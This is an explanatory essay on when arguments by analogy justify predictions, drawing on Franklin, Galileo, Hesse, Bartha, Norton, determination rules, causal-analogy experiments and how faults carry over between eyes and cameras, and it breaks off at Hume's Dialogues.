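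Mill could reply that he had already excluded likenesses we know to be irrelevant. This reply works, but it relies on knowledge about swans and lines that we can't get from the likeness itself. Swans gather because of how they live and breed, and line segments do neither.

The economist Stanley Jevons ran into the same problem in 1879. *The Material Theory of Induction* quotes the only rule he thought anyone could give, which is that the more closely two things resemble each other, the more likely they are to agree in other respects, "especially in points closely connected with those observed". The rule depends mostly on that last phrase, but it gives no way to tell which points are closely connected. Jevons advised people to look for the general laws behind an analogy rather than settle for the analogy itself.

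A relevant likeness can even be evidence against the conclusion. If someone argues for life on Mars by comparing it with Antarctica, the freezing temperatures the two places share count against life. Mill noticed a less obvious case in the Moon, which seemed to lack the air and water that life on Earth needs. Anything living on the Moon must therefore depend on causes absent from Earth. The more the Moon resembles Earth in other ways, the fewer differences there are that could supply such causes. Mill concluded that, once we know about the missing air and water, the remaining likenesses are evidence against life on the Moon, although a simple tally would count them in favor.

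### Connected systems of relations

Comparing whole patterns of relations avoids some of these difficulties. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of structure mapping describes how people do this. Gentner and Smith illustrate it by comparing a bathtub and the atmosphere.

To compare a bathtub with the atmosphere, we first match their parts. The water in the tub corresponds to the carbon dioxide in the air, the water coming in to emissions, and the water draining out to the removal of carbon dioxide. Each part has only one partner, so the drain cannot stand for both emissions and removal. If we match two relations, we also have to match the things they relate. We then look for another part of the bathtub's system of relations that we have not yet applied to the atmosphere, and carry it over. For example, the water in the tub goes down only if more drains out than comes in, so the carbon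 dioxide in the air should go down only if removal exceeds emissions.

Gentner found that people prefer to match large, connected systems of relations rather than isolated relations, and called this preference *systematicity*. It explains why people who compare the atmosphere to a bathtub don't conclude anything from the fact that bubble bath improves a bath, since that fact has nothing to do with the flow of water in and out.

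Matching a connected system of relations is better than counting separate features, because such a system is harder to match by accident. Every relation has to fit the same pairing of parts. Unlike a list of unconnected likenesses, the connections also help us decide what to carry over from one case to the other.

But a good structural match can still lead to a false conclusion. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, physicists found that heat flows from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid flows from where there is more of it to where there is less. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it moves, which is central to how we understand its flow, so it was natural to conclude that the total amount of heat stays the same too. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that it doesn't, because heat and work can be converted into each other. *The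 Material Theory of Induction* gives this as one of several analogies that looked strong until experiments produced new facts. Another was the inference that light needs a medium to carry it, as sound and water waves do.

The bathtub inference is correct because when an amount can change only by something entering or leaving, the change equals what comes in minus what goes out. This is true of carbon dioxide in the air as long as "emissions" and "removal" cover every way it can enter or leave. Someone who knows this needs the bathtub only to explain the point to others. Without that knowledge, they have only the resemblance to go on, and heat also closely resembles a fluid without being one.

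The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that systematicity depends on the form of our descriptions rather than their content, so an implausible analogy can score well if we describe it cleverly enough. It also points out that some good analogies, such as the one about the Moche pots, rely on surface features. These objections are less damaging if we take structure mapping as an account of how people find and develop analogies. Gentner and Smith treat judging whether an inference is true as a separate step after the matching.

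### Franklin's lightning

Franklin drew a good prediction about lightning from a long list of likenesses. Six of his twelve likenesses concern how lightning and the electrical fluid look, sound or smell, such as the crooked path and the sulphurous smell. The other six concern how they behave: metals conduct them, they can exist in water or ice, and they tear apart what they pass through, kill animals, melt metals and set fire to flammable substances. Franklin predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." In 1752 experimenters in France drew sparks from a tall pointed rod during a thunderstorm.

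The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against Mary Hesse's requirement that the known similarities be causally related to the predicted feature. Franklin's inference was reasonable even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve features and the attraction to points, only that they occurred together in the laboratory.

However, Franklin did more than list resemblances. His *Letter from Benjamin Franklin to John Mitchel dated April 29, 1749* proposes an electrical explanation of thunderstorms, some months before he wrote the list. He supposed, for example, that water strongly attracts "electrical fire", and that a charged body keeps its charge until a less charged one comes near, and then passes it across with a snap. More than a year later, he described further experiments in a letter that the National Humanities Center reproduces. He had used electricity to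 set fire to spirits without warming them first and to melt small amounts of copper, silver and gold, and so had produced two of lightning's effects himself. He mistakenly thought that the metals had melted without heat and that lightning might melt metal in the same way.

Franklin's argument can reasonably be read as having two steps. First, the likenesses were evidence that lightning *is* electricity. Second, if it is, it should be attracted to points, because every electrical discharge he had studied was. He did not need to know why points attract electricity.

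The strength of the first step depends on how surprising each likeness would be if lightning were something other than electricity. Suppose, for illustration, that each likeness is twice as probable if lightning is electrical as if it is not. Twelve independent likenesses would then multiply the odds that lightning is electrical by 2¹², or 4,096. The twelve on the list are not independent, since anything violent enough to melt metal will probably also start fires. But if they amount to only four independent likenesses, they still multiply the odds by 16.

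Reid's likenesses are much weaker evidence by this test. A lifeless planet would also orbit the Sun, obey gravity and perhaps have moons, so these features are about as probable on a lifeless planet as on an inhabited one. Each of them barely changes the odds that a planet is inhabited, and a hundred more of the same kind would barely change those odds either.

Franklin's case therefore suggests that we can argue from an analogy without knowing how the cause works. But his list of likenesses was good evidence because one underlying nature would explain both the likenesses and the attraction to points. Unless we suppose such a shared nature, a sulphurous smell gives us no reason to expect an attraction to pointed metal.

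### Surface analogies and deep causes

In a 2008 essay on surface analogies and deep causes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, compared arguments from resemblance to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. No law of nature requires two things that share one property to share another. He accepted that things that are alike in some ways are often alike in others, but thought that by the time we can rely on this, we usually have some idea of how they work inside.

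Yudkowsky's main example was the hope that a neural network would be intelligent because, like the brain, it consists of many connected units working in parallel. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. When an adding circuit gives the wrong sum, its designer can look for the faulty step, but a designer who expected a network to think only because it resembled a brain has no such step to look for when it fails.

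A later commenter remarked that this example is less convincing now, because neural networks are the basis of the most capable AI systems. Anyone who expected them to succeed because of the resemblance would have been right. But the small networks of the 1980s also had many connected units working in parallel, and they did not become intelligent, so the resemblance alone could not show which networks would succeed.

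Some of the essay's first commenters defended resemblance, one of them by appealing to simplicity. Suppose that X has a hundred properties and we know only that Y has one of them. The hypothesis that Y has all the others is simpler, and so more probable, than any particular mixture of shared and unshared properties. But complete agreement is only one of the 2⁹⁹ possible combinations of the other ninety-nine properties, and the commenter accepted that some difference between X and Y is more likely than none.

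Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky's "deep causes" were themselves surface analogies. Yudkowsky liked to explain human judgments by the "cognitive algorithms" that produce them. The commenter said we know that neurons exist, but these algorithms are only descriptions, and their inventor can make them do whatever he likes. The economist Robin Hanson added that a likeness may seem superficial to one person but causal to another who understands the ideas behind it.

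The commenter has a point when nobody can check the supposed cause independently, because calling a mental process an algorithm is then just another comparison. The point is weaker against another of Yudkowsky's examples, a computer chip that adds. An engineer can prove from the behaviour of its transistors that the chip will add correctly, and the proof would hold even if nobody had ever seen an abacus. She still relies on a likeness, because she expects these transistors to behave like the ones she has tested. But she knows which likeness matters, and she can change a transistor and see whether the sum comes out wrong.

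## What does a shared cause add?

Schaumann could infer pain relief from the mouse's stiff tail because morphine stiffens the tail through the same action on the nervous system that relieves pain. If a drug stiffened the tail by acting directly on the muscles, the likeness would be just as close, but it would be no reason to expect pain relief. A causal analogy depends on a *shared mechanism*, meaning that the same kind of causal process produces the feature in both source and target. Philosophers disagree about how much we need to know about such a mechanism before relying on it.

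### Hesse's causal condition

An argument from a shared cause is only as good as the evidence that the cause is at work in both places. Aristotle explained the saltiness of the sea by comparing it with the saltiness of sweat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he justified the comparison with the general principle that everything that grows leaves an earthy residue like that of burning. This was the right kind of argument, but he had the cause wrong, because most of the sea's salt comes from rocks that rain and rivers wear away.

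In 1966 Mary Hesse set three conditions for a good scientific analogy:

1. The source and target share some observable properties.
2. The vertical relations in the source are causal, and we have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation holds in the target.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the source.

The requirement that two things be observably alike is the easiest to give up. Gravity and the force between electric charges do not look alike, but they obey field laws of the same form, and physicists have used methods developed for one to study the other.

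The causal condition is more useful, but Norton (2011) points out in *Analogy* that many failed analogies meet a condition of this kind. For example, water fills the seas on Earth, and living underwater is causally connected with having gills. People who expected seas on the Moon were right about how seas form but wrong about the Moon, which has no water to fill them.

Norton also complains that Hesse never settles what a cause is. She lists several theories, including that causes regularly occur together with their effects and that causes produce their effects, and these theories can conflict in particular cases. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a formal rule for analogies. It matters less in a laboratory, where two researchers can agree that a drug cures mice by killing a bacterium even if they disagree about what causation is.

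The condition about essential differences needs a more important change, because whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion we want to draw. Hesse thought that physicists had to give up comparing heat with a fluid once they found that the total amount of heat can change. But the comparison still gives the right temperatures when heat flows steadily through a block and does no work, because as much heat leaves the block as enters it. It fails for a steam engine, which turns some of the heat into work.

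### Bartha's two requirements

Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, starts from the particular inference someone wants to make. He requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature, and some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The second requirement means there must be no critical difference. In a causal analogy, a *critical difference* is a difference between source and target in something the feature causally depends on.

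Suppose a drug cures a lung infection in mice, and we predict that it will cure people too. We meet Bartha's first requirement by describing how the cure works. The gut absorbs the drug, and the blood carries it to the lungs, where it kills the bacterium. We can then look for a critical difference at each step. If the human liver destroys the drug before it reaches the lungs, the prediction fails, however closely mice resemble people in other ways. Mice also have tails and people don't, but this difference doesn't affect the prediction because no step of the cure involves a tail.

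Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, describes reasoning by analogy as a discussion between an enthusiastic advocate and a polite but moderately sceptical critic. Once the advocate has explained the connection in the source case, the critic has to find some part of it that the target lacks, and other differences don't count, however many there are.

Bartha's requirements are easier to meet when we know little about the target, because we are then less likely to know of a critical difference. This is acceptable if we only want to call the conclusion plausible, since later testing may reveal a critical difference. If we want to call it probable, we need evidence that there is no such difference.

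### Pietsch's principle

Pietsch begins with the idea that a predictive analogy gives the right answer if and only if the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the predicted feature. He then raises several exceptions.

Sometimes a prediction is right even though a relevant cause has changed. A lit match can start a fire, but not in a room with nothing to burn. Two changes can also cancel out. A dropped stone accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon. But in a lift on the Moon that accelerates upwards at 8.2, the stone would approach the floor as it does on Earth. A different cause can have the same effect, as when an electric field gives a charged body the acceleration that gravity would have given it.

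In other cases a prediction fails even though the difference we noticed does not affect the feature we predicted. For example, the strength of a planet's gravity does not affect its magnetic field, but both depend on the planet. Different gravity may therefore be a sign that we are on another planet, with a different magnetic field. A prediction can also fail because people have defined a word differently in the two cases.

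Pietsch deals with the cancelling causes by considering all the differences together. The Moon's weaker gravity and the moving lift each affect the stone, but together they make no difference. For the planets, he points out that the correlation comes from a common cause. If the planet has changed, something relevant to the magnetic field has changed too, so the principle doesn't support the prediction. He adds that the differences must be irrelevant both causally and by definition.

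He also judges relevance against a background of everything the source and target have in common. A switch is irrelevant to a light if the light stays on when someone turns the switch off and nothing else that matters changes. Without a fixed background, almost anything could be relevant to almost anything else. For example, the position of the stars at someone's birth normally has no effect on their life, but a horoscope might frighten a superstitious person so much that it comes true.

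With these changes, the principle describes well what must be true for a prediction to succeed, but it is hard to use as a test. The most direct way to show that the differences between mice and people don't affect the cure is to find people whom the drug cures, which is what we wanted to predict. So we usually have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the drug kills the bacterium in a sample of human tissue.

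### Used cars and determination rules

We can know what a feature depends on without knowing how to calculate it. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, gives the example of Bob and Sue, who each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback in good condition. A dealer offers Sue $3,500 for hers as a trade-in, and Bob concludes that he could get about the same for his. But if Sue's car is red, Bob can't conclude that his is red too. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so their degree of similarity can't explain why the first argument is good and the second is bad.

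The difference is that Bob knows what the price of a car depends on. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, call this kind of knowledge a *determination rule*. We can write it as

Q = F(P₁, …, Pₖ)

where Q is the value of the car and P₁ to Pₖ are its make, model, design, engine, condition and year. F is whatever function turns these facts into a price. Bob doesn't need to know F. He needs to know only that there is such a function and that it is the same for both cars. If all the Ps match, the Qs must match too, so one price is enough to give him the other.

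Someone who examines one red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak can expect the same of other red robins, because a bird's species largely determines its proportions. But if the beak is scratched, they wouldn't expect the next robin's beak to be scratched too.

People can disagree about which facts belong in the rule. Bartha's version of the car example includes mileage, accident history and colour. If buyers pay more for red cars, colour belongs in the rule, and Bob should have asked about it. This is a disagreement about car buyers, so sales records could settle it. The rule also has limits, because the same car might fetch a different price in another country or ten years later.

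Determination rules need not be causal. An American zip code determines which state an address is in, but only because the postal service assigned the codes that way. Davies and Russell also note that a disease determines its symptoms better than the symptoms determine the disease. A doctor can reason from symptoms to a disease, but less safely, because several diseases may produce the same symptoms.

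### Mountains on the Moon

In 1610 Galileo used what he knew about light to measure mountains that nobody could visit. As the Moon waxes, the line between its bright and dark parts moves across its face. Through his telescope Galileo saw that this line was uneven, and that points of light appeared in the dark area ahead of it and grew until they joined the bright part. He had seen the same thing on Earth, where the rising sun lights the mountain tops while the plains are still in shadow.

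Galileo could then work out how high the mountains were. A ray of sunlight that just touches the Moon's surface at the shadow line continues straight over the dark ground. If it lights a peak farther along, the peak must be high enough to reach the ray. He saw some peaks lit more than a twentieth of the Moon's diameter beyond the shadow line. He took the diameter to be about 2,000 miles, so this distance was about 100 miles.

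The ray meets the Moon's radius at a right angle where it touches the surface. The centre of the Moon, the point on the shadow line and the mountain top therefore form a right-angled triangle with short sides of 1,000 and 100 miles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the centre to the peak is

√(1,000² + 100²) = √1,010,000 ≈ 1,005 miles.

The radius accounts for 1,000 of these miles, so the mountain is about 5 miles high. Norton reports that Galileo's own figure was four miles, and that this compares well with modern measurements. The result is sensitive to the distance he measured, since a peak that lit up 80 miles beyond the line would be about 3.2 miles high.

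Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon needed light to travel in straight lines there, as it does on Earth. He didn't need the Moon to resemble the Earth in any other way, and he didn't assume that its mountains were as high as Earth's. He could have been wrong about the light, because, as he himself suggested, a substance denser than the space around it might cover the Moon and affect the light. If this layer bent sunlight strongly enough, some of the bright points he saw might have been mirages. That difference between the Moon and the Earth would have been critical to his argument, whereas the Moon's lack of trees is not.

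### Do local facts do all the work?

Norton concludes from cases like this that analogy has no general rules. He thinks each good analogical inference is justified by a particular fact about both systems, which he calls the "fact of analogy". For Galileo, it is the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the moving dark patterns on the Moon, just as they cast shadows on Earth. Once we accept this, the existence of mountains on the Moon follows by geometry, and the Earth is only a convenient example. Norton says Galileo could equally have described a person turning their head in a lantern-lit room, where the nose would catch the light before the rest of the face.

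Engineers treat some analogies as facts in just this way. When hot gas flows through a cool tube, it loses momentum through friction with the walls, and it also loses heat to them. According to the Reynolds analogy, named after the nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds, the same process carries both away, so that

St = f/8

where f measures the loss of momentum and St the transfer of heat. Engineers can find f fairly easily from the drop in pressure along the tube. If f is 0.02, St should be 0.0025, and they can work out the heat transfer without the much harder job of measuring it. To find out how far to trust the analogy, they test the equation. They have found that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow and wrong for liquids, and that it also fails when the flow is smooth. Nobody could have learned this by counting the ways in which heat resembles momentum.

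Bartha agrees that Norton's account works for Galileo and for the Reynolds analogy, but argues that it leaves out many reasonable inferences. The physicists who compared atoms with tuning forks had no separate evidence that atoms vibrate in that way, because that was the idea they wanted to test. By Norton's standard the idea was unjustified, yet many people at the time thought it plausible. Bartha accepts that when an analogy turns out to be right, people nearly always find a fact that covers both source and target, though perhaps only at the end of the inquiry.

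Bartha and Norton are partly talking about different conclusions. Bartha can explain why the tuning forks were a good enough reason to measure the spectra, and Norton is right to ask for evidence about the atoms themselves before anyone believes the conclusion.

### Likenesses that count against the conclusion

If what matters is how a feature depends on other things, a closer likeness can make a prediction less probable. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay pointed out that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is extremely cold, like Antarctica, but about 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer and so resembled Antarctica less.

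Life in Antarctica gives more support to life on ancient Mars than to life on Mars today, because the microbes live there in spite of the cold. Judging by overall similarity would lead to the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against Gentner's idea that an analogy is stronger when its matching relations are more connected, since the cold is part of the network of causes in both places. The Antarctic microbes still show that cold doesn't always rule out life.

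In 2008 the psychologists Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak tested whether people take such preventive causes into account. Colhoun and Gentner repeated one of their experiments with 70 students in *Inference processes in causal analogies*. Each student read about pairs of imaginary animals. The first animal in each pair had two properties that each tended to cause an effect, one property that tended to prevent it, and the effect itself. The second animal had only some of these properties, and the students did not know whether it had the effect. One group rated how similar the animals were, and the other rated how likely the second animal was to have the effect. Colhoun and Gentner plot the similarity ratings from 0 to 10 and the effect ratings from 0 to 100.

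| Properties of the second animal | Average similarity | Average rating for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both causes and the preventive property | 7.53 | 74.4 |
| Both causes only | 6.35 | 89.4 |
| One cause and the preventive property | 5.01 | 46.1 |

Removing the preventive property made the animals less similar but made the students more confident about the effect, as Lee and Holyoak had found. The students' greater confidence was sensible. Suppose that each cause independently produces the effect 70 per cent of the time, and that the preventive property independently blocks it 20 per cent of the time. Two causes will then produce the effect 91 per cent of the time, because both fail only 9 per cent of the time. Adding the preventive property lowers this to about 73 per cent, and then removing one of the causes lowers it to 56 per cent. The students' ratings come in the same order.

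Colhoun and Gentner replied that an analogy usually supports several conclusions, so its strength should not depend on only one of them. They gave another 22 students a list of possible conclusions about each animal and asked which were probably true. On average, the students accepted 81 per cent of the conclusions for the animals with all three properties, 54 per cent for those with only the two causes, and 41 per cent for the rest. This order matches the similarity ratings.

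But this result depends on which conclusions were on the list. For the animals without the preventive property, the list included the suggestions that they had it after all, which no student accepted, and that it prevented the effect in them, which few accepted. If we leave out every conclusion about the preventive property, the students accepted about 85 per cent of the rest for the animals with only the two causes and 81 per cent for the animals with all three properties. An average over other things Mars might share with Antarctica also doesn't help someone judge whether Mars has life.

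Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010) and Colhoun and Gentner all think people use the first animal to build a causal picture of the second. Holyoak and his colleagues treat the causal reasoning as part of the analogy, and their theory, which is based on probability, predicted people's judgments. Colhoun and Gentner think people first match the two animals and then reason about causes as a separate step. Holyoak and his colleagues later added that causes also help people decide which parts of the two cases correspond. When the match is unclear, removing a preventive cause can make people less confident, because they have one fewer clue to it.

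### How much does a shared mechanism add?

We can put the causal account into a simple formula. Let m be the probability that the mechanism that produces feature Q in the source is also at work in the target. Let q be the chance that the target has Q if the mechanism is at work there, and b the chance that it has Q if the mechanism is not. The mechanism is either at work in the target or it isn't, so

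P(Q in target) = m·q + (1 − m)·b.

Suppose a drug has cured an infection in mice, and we think there is an 80 per cent chance (m) that it works the same way in people. If it does, it would cure 90 per cent of patients (q). Otherwise, 10 per cent (b) would recover anyway. A patient's chance of recovery is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Without the shared mechanism it would be 0.10, so the possibility of a shared mechanism adds 0.64, which in general is m × (q − b).

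All the values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | m | q | b | P(Q in target) | Change from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is probably shared | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | +0.64 |
| The mechanism is probably not shared | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 | +0.16 |
| Most patients recover anyway | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.94 | +0.04 |
| The shared mechanism tends to prevent Q | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

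When most patients recover anyway, the prediction is very likely to be right, but the evidence from the mouse adds almost nothing to that likelihood. Anyone who counted each recovery as a success for the analogy would be misled. The last row represents cases like the cold on Mars, where a shared cause makes the feature less likely.

The formula can also represent most of Pietsch's exceptions. Another possible cause of the same effect raises b, and anything in the target that might cancel the mechanism's effect lowers q. A general resemblance between source and target can raise the final probability only by changing our estimate of one of these three numbers, usually m. The resemblance doesn't raise m if we would expect it whether or not the mechanism was shared.

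People often overestimate the chance that a mechanism will work in the target when it depends on many conditions. Pietsch points out that if we don't know whether the target shares a relevant circumstance, the inference is only as reliable as the chance that it does. Suppose a drug can work in people only if five conditions hold, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding. Each condition is likely to hold, but the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

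The value of q matters too. The determination rule for cars sets q to 1, because cars that match in every listed respect must have the same price. In practice, similar cars sell for only roughly the same price. Davies therefore proposed a statistical version of determination, which he called "uniformity".

The formula doesn't give the value of m. If we can say only that m is between 0.2 and 0.8, then on the values for the drug the patient's chance of recovery is between 26 and 74 per cent. That range may justify a trial of the drug, but it would be misleading to choose a number in the middle and call it the probability. When the target is inaccessible, nobody can run a trial on it, so the evidence for m has to come from elsewhere.

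### If we know the mechanism, why do we need the source?

Some philosophers have argued that a good analogy doesn't need its source case. If we know that a mechanism produces a feature, and that the target has the mechanism, we can conclude directly that the target has the feature. Without this knowledge, the analogy is weak.

Some analogies are no longer needed as evidence once the cause is understood. To follow Galileo's argument that the Moon has mountains, readers needed to understand shadows, and the mountains on Earth only helped him explain the point. A doctor who already knew exactly how a drug acts in the human body would not need to test it on mice.

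But we often know that two things depend on the same factors without knowing what those factors will produce. Before Bob spoke to Sue, he knew that matching cars have matching prices, but he couldn't have worked out that his car was worth $3,500. Davies and Russell make this a requirement, which they call the non-redundancy problem. Our background knowledge must justify carrying the conclusion over from the source, but it must not be enough to reach the conclusion without the source.

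Determination rules meet this requirement because they are weaker than ordinary general laws. For example, we may know that either every car leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pays a toll or none does. We can't tell from this whether we will have to pay, but once we see one driver pay, we know that we will too. Similarly, Davies and Russell note that nobody can work out a language's vocabulary and grammar from facts about the country where people speak it. But nationality determines native language, with a few exceptions, so someone who hears one Hungarian speak has a good idea of what language the next one will speak.

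We can also know that a mechanism is shared without understanding it in detail, as Franklin did when he inferred that lightning is electrical. In terms of the formula, we may have good evidence for m and learn q only by studying the source. This is why researchers who already expect a drug to act the same way in mice and people still test it on mice to find out how well it works.

### Mathematics has no causes

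Mathematicians make successful predictions by analogy even though numbers and shapes don't cause anything. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the greatest area. By analogy, we might guess, correctly, that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the greatest volume. Hesse's causal condition would rule out this argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as an objection to the condition.

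Bartha answers by checking whether any part of the proof for rectangles depends on there being only two dimensions. If a rectangle has sides a and b, its perimeter fixes the sum a + b, and its area is the product ab. When positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is greatest when they are equal, so the rectangle with the largest area for a given perimeter is a square.

A box with sides a, b and c has surface area 2(ab + bc + ca), so fixing the surface area fixes the sum of ab, bc and ca. Their product is a²b²c², the square of the volume. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have the greatest product when they are equal, so the volume is greatest when ab, bc and ca are equal, which happens only when a, b and c are equal. This fact about sums and products explains both results.

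This fact supports the argument in the way a shared mechanism supports an argument about drugs. Without such a reason, patterns in two and three dimensions can easily mislead us, as they did with the ball that eventually sticks out of its box. The guess about the cube was still reasonable before anyone had written out the proof for boxes, and it gave people something to try to prove.

Legal arguments also rely on connections that are not causal. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable for a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, because the customer had no chance to examine the contents before drinking it. A later court extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. It did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Lifts and cranes are more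 like each other than either is like ginger beer, but the reason for the rule applied to the lift and not to the crane.

So the claim that predictive analogies need a shared cause applies only to features that have causes, such as whether a drug cures a disease or whether a planet has life. In mathematics and law, the feature depends on something else, which the source and target have to share.

### Water and twisted bars

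Fluid models are a harder case, because the feature they predict does have a cause. When someone twists a steel bar, the stress is greater in some parts than in others. Some water models share their equations with a twisted bar. In these models, water circulates in a tube with the same cross-section as the bar, and its speed at each point corresponds to the stress at that point in the bar.

For example, an ideal fluid that flows past a small round obstacle moves twice as fast at the sides of the obstacle as it does farther away. It follows that a small round hole along the length of a twisted bar doubles the stress at the edge of the hole. This is useful because bars tend to break where the stress is greatest. But no single physical process produces both the flow in water and the stress in steel. The stress arises because steel resists being pulled out of shape, which water doesn't do.

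An equation describes how something behaves but doesn't cause that behavior, so calling the equation itself the shared mechanism stretches the word too far. It is better to accept that a predictive analogy can succeed without a shared mechanism, and to ask what the engineers rely on instead.

The engineers have separate evidence about each system. Experiments on steel show that its stresses follow the equation, and experiments on water show how closely its flow does. In each case the equation describes the effects of that system's own causes. The engineers know that the two patterns depend in the same way on the shape of the cross-section, so they have a determination rule that covers both. They can therefore measure the water's flow instead of solving the equation on paper, which may be easier for a complicated shape.

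The prediction fails when the equation no longer holds for the steel. If someone twists the bar so hard that parts of it give way and stay bent, the stress there no longer follows the equation, while the water flows exactly as before. An engineer can't detect this from the model and has to know it from tests on steel.

Shared equations can support a prediction without a shared cause, but only as far as we have independent evidence that the target obeys them. The physicists who treated heat as a fluid had no tests showing that the analogy would fail for engines.

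## When do the faults of a familiar thing carry over to an unfamiliar one?

People often see a familiar thing go wrong and warn, by analogy, that something new will go wrong in the same way. Such a warning needs as much support as any other prediction, but it is easy to accept too quickly because it sounds cautious.

### The missing premise

The argument usually has three lines:

1. The source resembles the target.
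2. The source has fault D.
3. So the target has D.

Each human eye has a blind spot. If you close your left eye and look straight ahead with your right, a small object about 15 degrees to the right of where you are looking will disappear. An octopus's eye has no blind spot, though it looks much like ours, with a pupil, an iris, a lens and a light-sensitive retina at the back. Someone who reasoned from that resemblance would wrongly expect the octopus to have one.

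In vertebrates (animals with backbones), the light-sensitive cells face away from the light, and the nerve fibres that carry their signals run across the front of the retina. The fibres pass through a hole in the retina to reach the brain. The hole has no light-sensitive cells, so the eye can't see anything there. In an octopus, the fibres leave from the back of the retina and don't need a hole.

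The three-line argument says nothing about what produces the fault. A complete version would be:

1. The source has fault D.
2. Process M produces D in the source.
3. M is also at work in the target.
4. Nothing in the target stops M from producing D.
5. So the target has D.

The argument no longer relies on the general likeness between source and target, except as possible evidence for line 3. This likeness is poor evidence here, because both kinds of eye need a lens and a retina to form an image, whichever way the fibres run.

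We also have to describe M precisely. In many digital cameras, some of the wiring lies in front of the light-sensitive parts of the chip, as the nerve fibres do in our eyes. But the wires run out to the edge of the chip, so they don't leave a hole in the picture. Wiring in front of the retina therefore produces a blind spot only if it also passes through the retina.

Suppose biologists discover a deep-sea fish with long, tube-shaped eyes. Its eyes look less like ours than an octopus's do, but we can confidently predict that they have a blind spot, because the fish and humans inherited the same way of growing an eye from common ancestors. In a vertebrate embryo, the retina grows out of the brain and folds into a cup, which leaves the nerve fibres on the inside. The octopus's eye evolved separately, and its retina forms from the outer layer of the embryo.

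When a feature carries over from a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one, whether it is a fault has to be judged separately for each. Most people never notice their blind spots, because each eye sees what the other misses. But the same gap would be a serious defect in a single camera that has to track aircraft.

### Where faults come from

The blind spot comes from the history of vertebrates, and seeing doesn't require it. We should expect a fault like this only in things that share that history or happen to be built the same way.

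Other faults come from the task. A simple lens focuses light by bending it, and it bends blue light more than red. For a thin lens,

1/f = (n − 1) × K

where f is the distance at which the lens focuses light from far away, K depends on how curved its surfaces are, and n measures how strongly the material bends light. For one common optical glass, n is about 1.522 for blue light and 1.514 for red. If blue light comes to a focus 100 millimetres behind the lens, red light comes to a focus about 101.6 millimetres behind it. No single position gives a sharp image in both colours.

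Human eyes, octopus eyes and cameras with a single glass lens all have this fault. They differ in material and history, but they all focus by bending light.

How we describe the task matters. Colour blur comes from focusing with a lens, not from seeing in general. A curved mirror can also form an image, as in a scallop's eye, and it doesn't blur colours in this way because it reflects every colour at the same angle.

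Another kind of blur affects mirrors as well as lenses. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so two points blur together if the angle between them, in radians, is less than about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the opening. For green light and a pupil or mirror 3 millimetres wide, this angle is about 0.013 degrees. If we know only that a target forms images with light, we can predict this blur. If we also know that it uses a simple lens, we can predict colour blur.

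A designer may be able to correct such a fault. In the eighteenth century, opticians learned to combine two kinds of glass so that their colour errors nearly cancelled. Most good camera lenses now use some version of this method. The process that blurs colours still occurs in each piece of glass, but line 4 of the argument is false for the lens as a whole.

Faults can also spread by copying. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, so the eye reduces any mixture of wavelengths to three signals. A pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light produce the same signals and look identical. An ordinary colour camera also records three values at each point, so it too confuses many lights that a finer instrument could tell apart. Camera makers chose three values because they were making pictures for human eyes, though nothing about light requires that number.

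A camera shares this limit only as far as it copies our eyes. Its filters don't match our cells exactly, so it doesn't confuse exactly the same pairs of lights. Some satellite cameras measure hundreds of wavelength bands, because geologists use them to identify minerals and don't need them to see as we do. People can also copy a fault without noticing it. An engineer who reproduced a human retina fibre by fibre would also reproduce its blind spot.

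| Limit of the human eye | What produces it | Octopus eye | Simple colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | Nerve fibres pass through the retina | No | No |
| Colour blur | The lens bends blue light more than red | Yes | Yes |
| Reduces light to three signals | Three kinds of cell, or three filters chosen to suit them | No, most species have only one kind of cell | Yes |

The camera shares more of these limits with us than the octopus does, even though the octopus's eye is living tissue. An overall measure of resemblance would be the same for every row, so it couldn't predict this pattern.

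### Cleanthes and the great machine

The best-known dispute about carrying faults over to something beyond experience concerns God. Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) is a conversation among three characters. Cleanthes thinks we can learn about God from experience, Demea thinks God's nature is beyond our understanding, and Philo is a sceptic.

Cleanthes compares the world to one great machine made up of countless smaller ones. He says that means fit ends throughout nature, as they do in the things people make. He reasons that similar effects have similar causes, and concludes that the maker of nature has a mind somewhat like ours, with much greater powers. Later in the *Dialogues*, he asks Philo to consider the anatomy of the eye and say whether it immediately gives him the idea of a designer.

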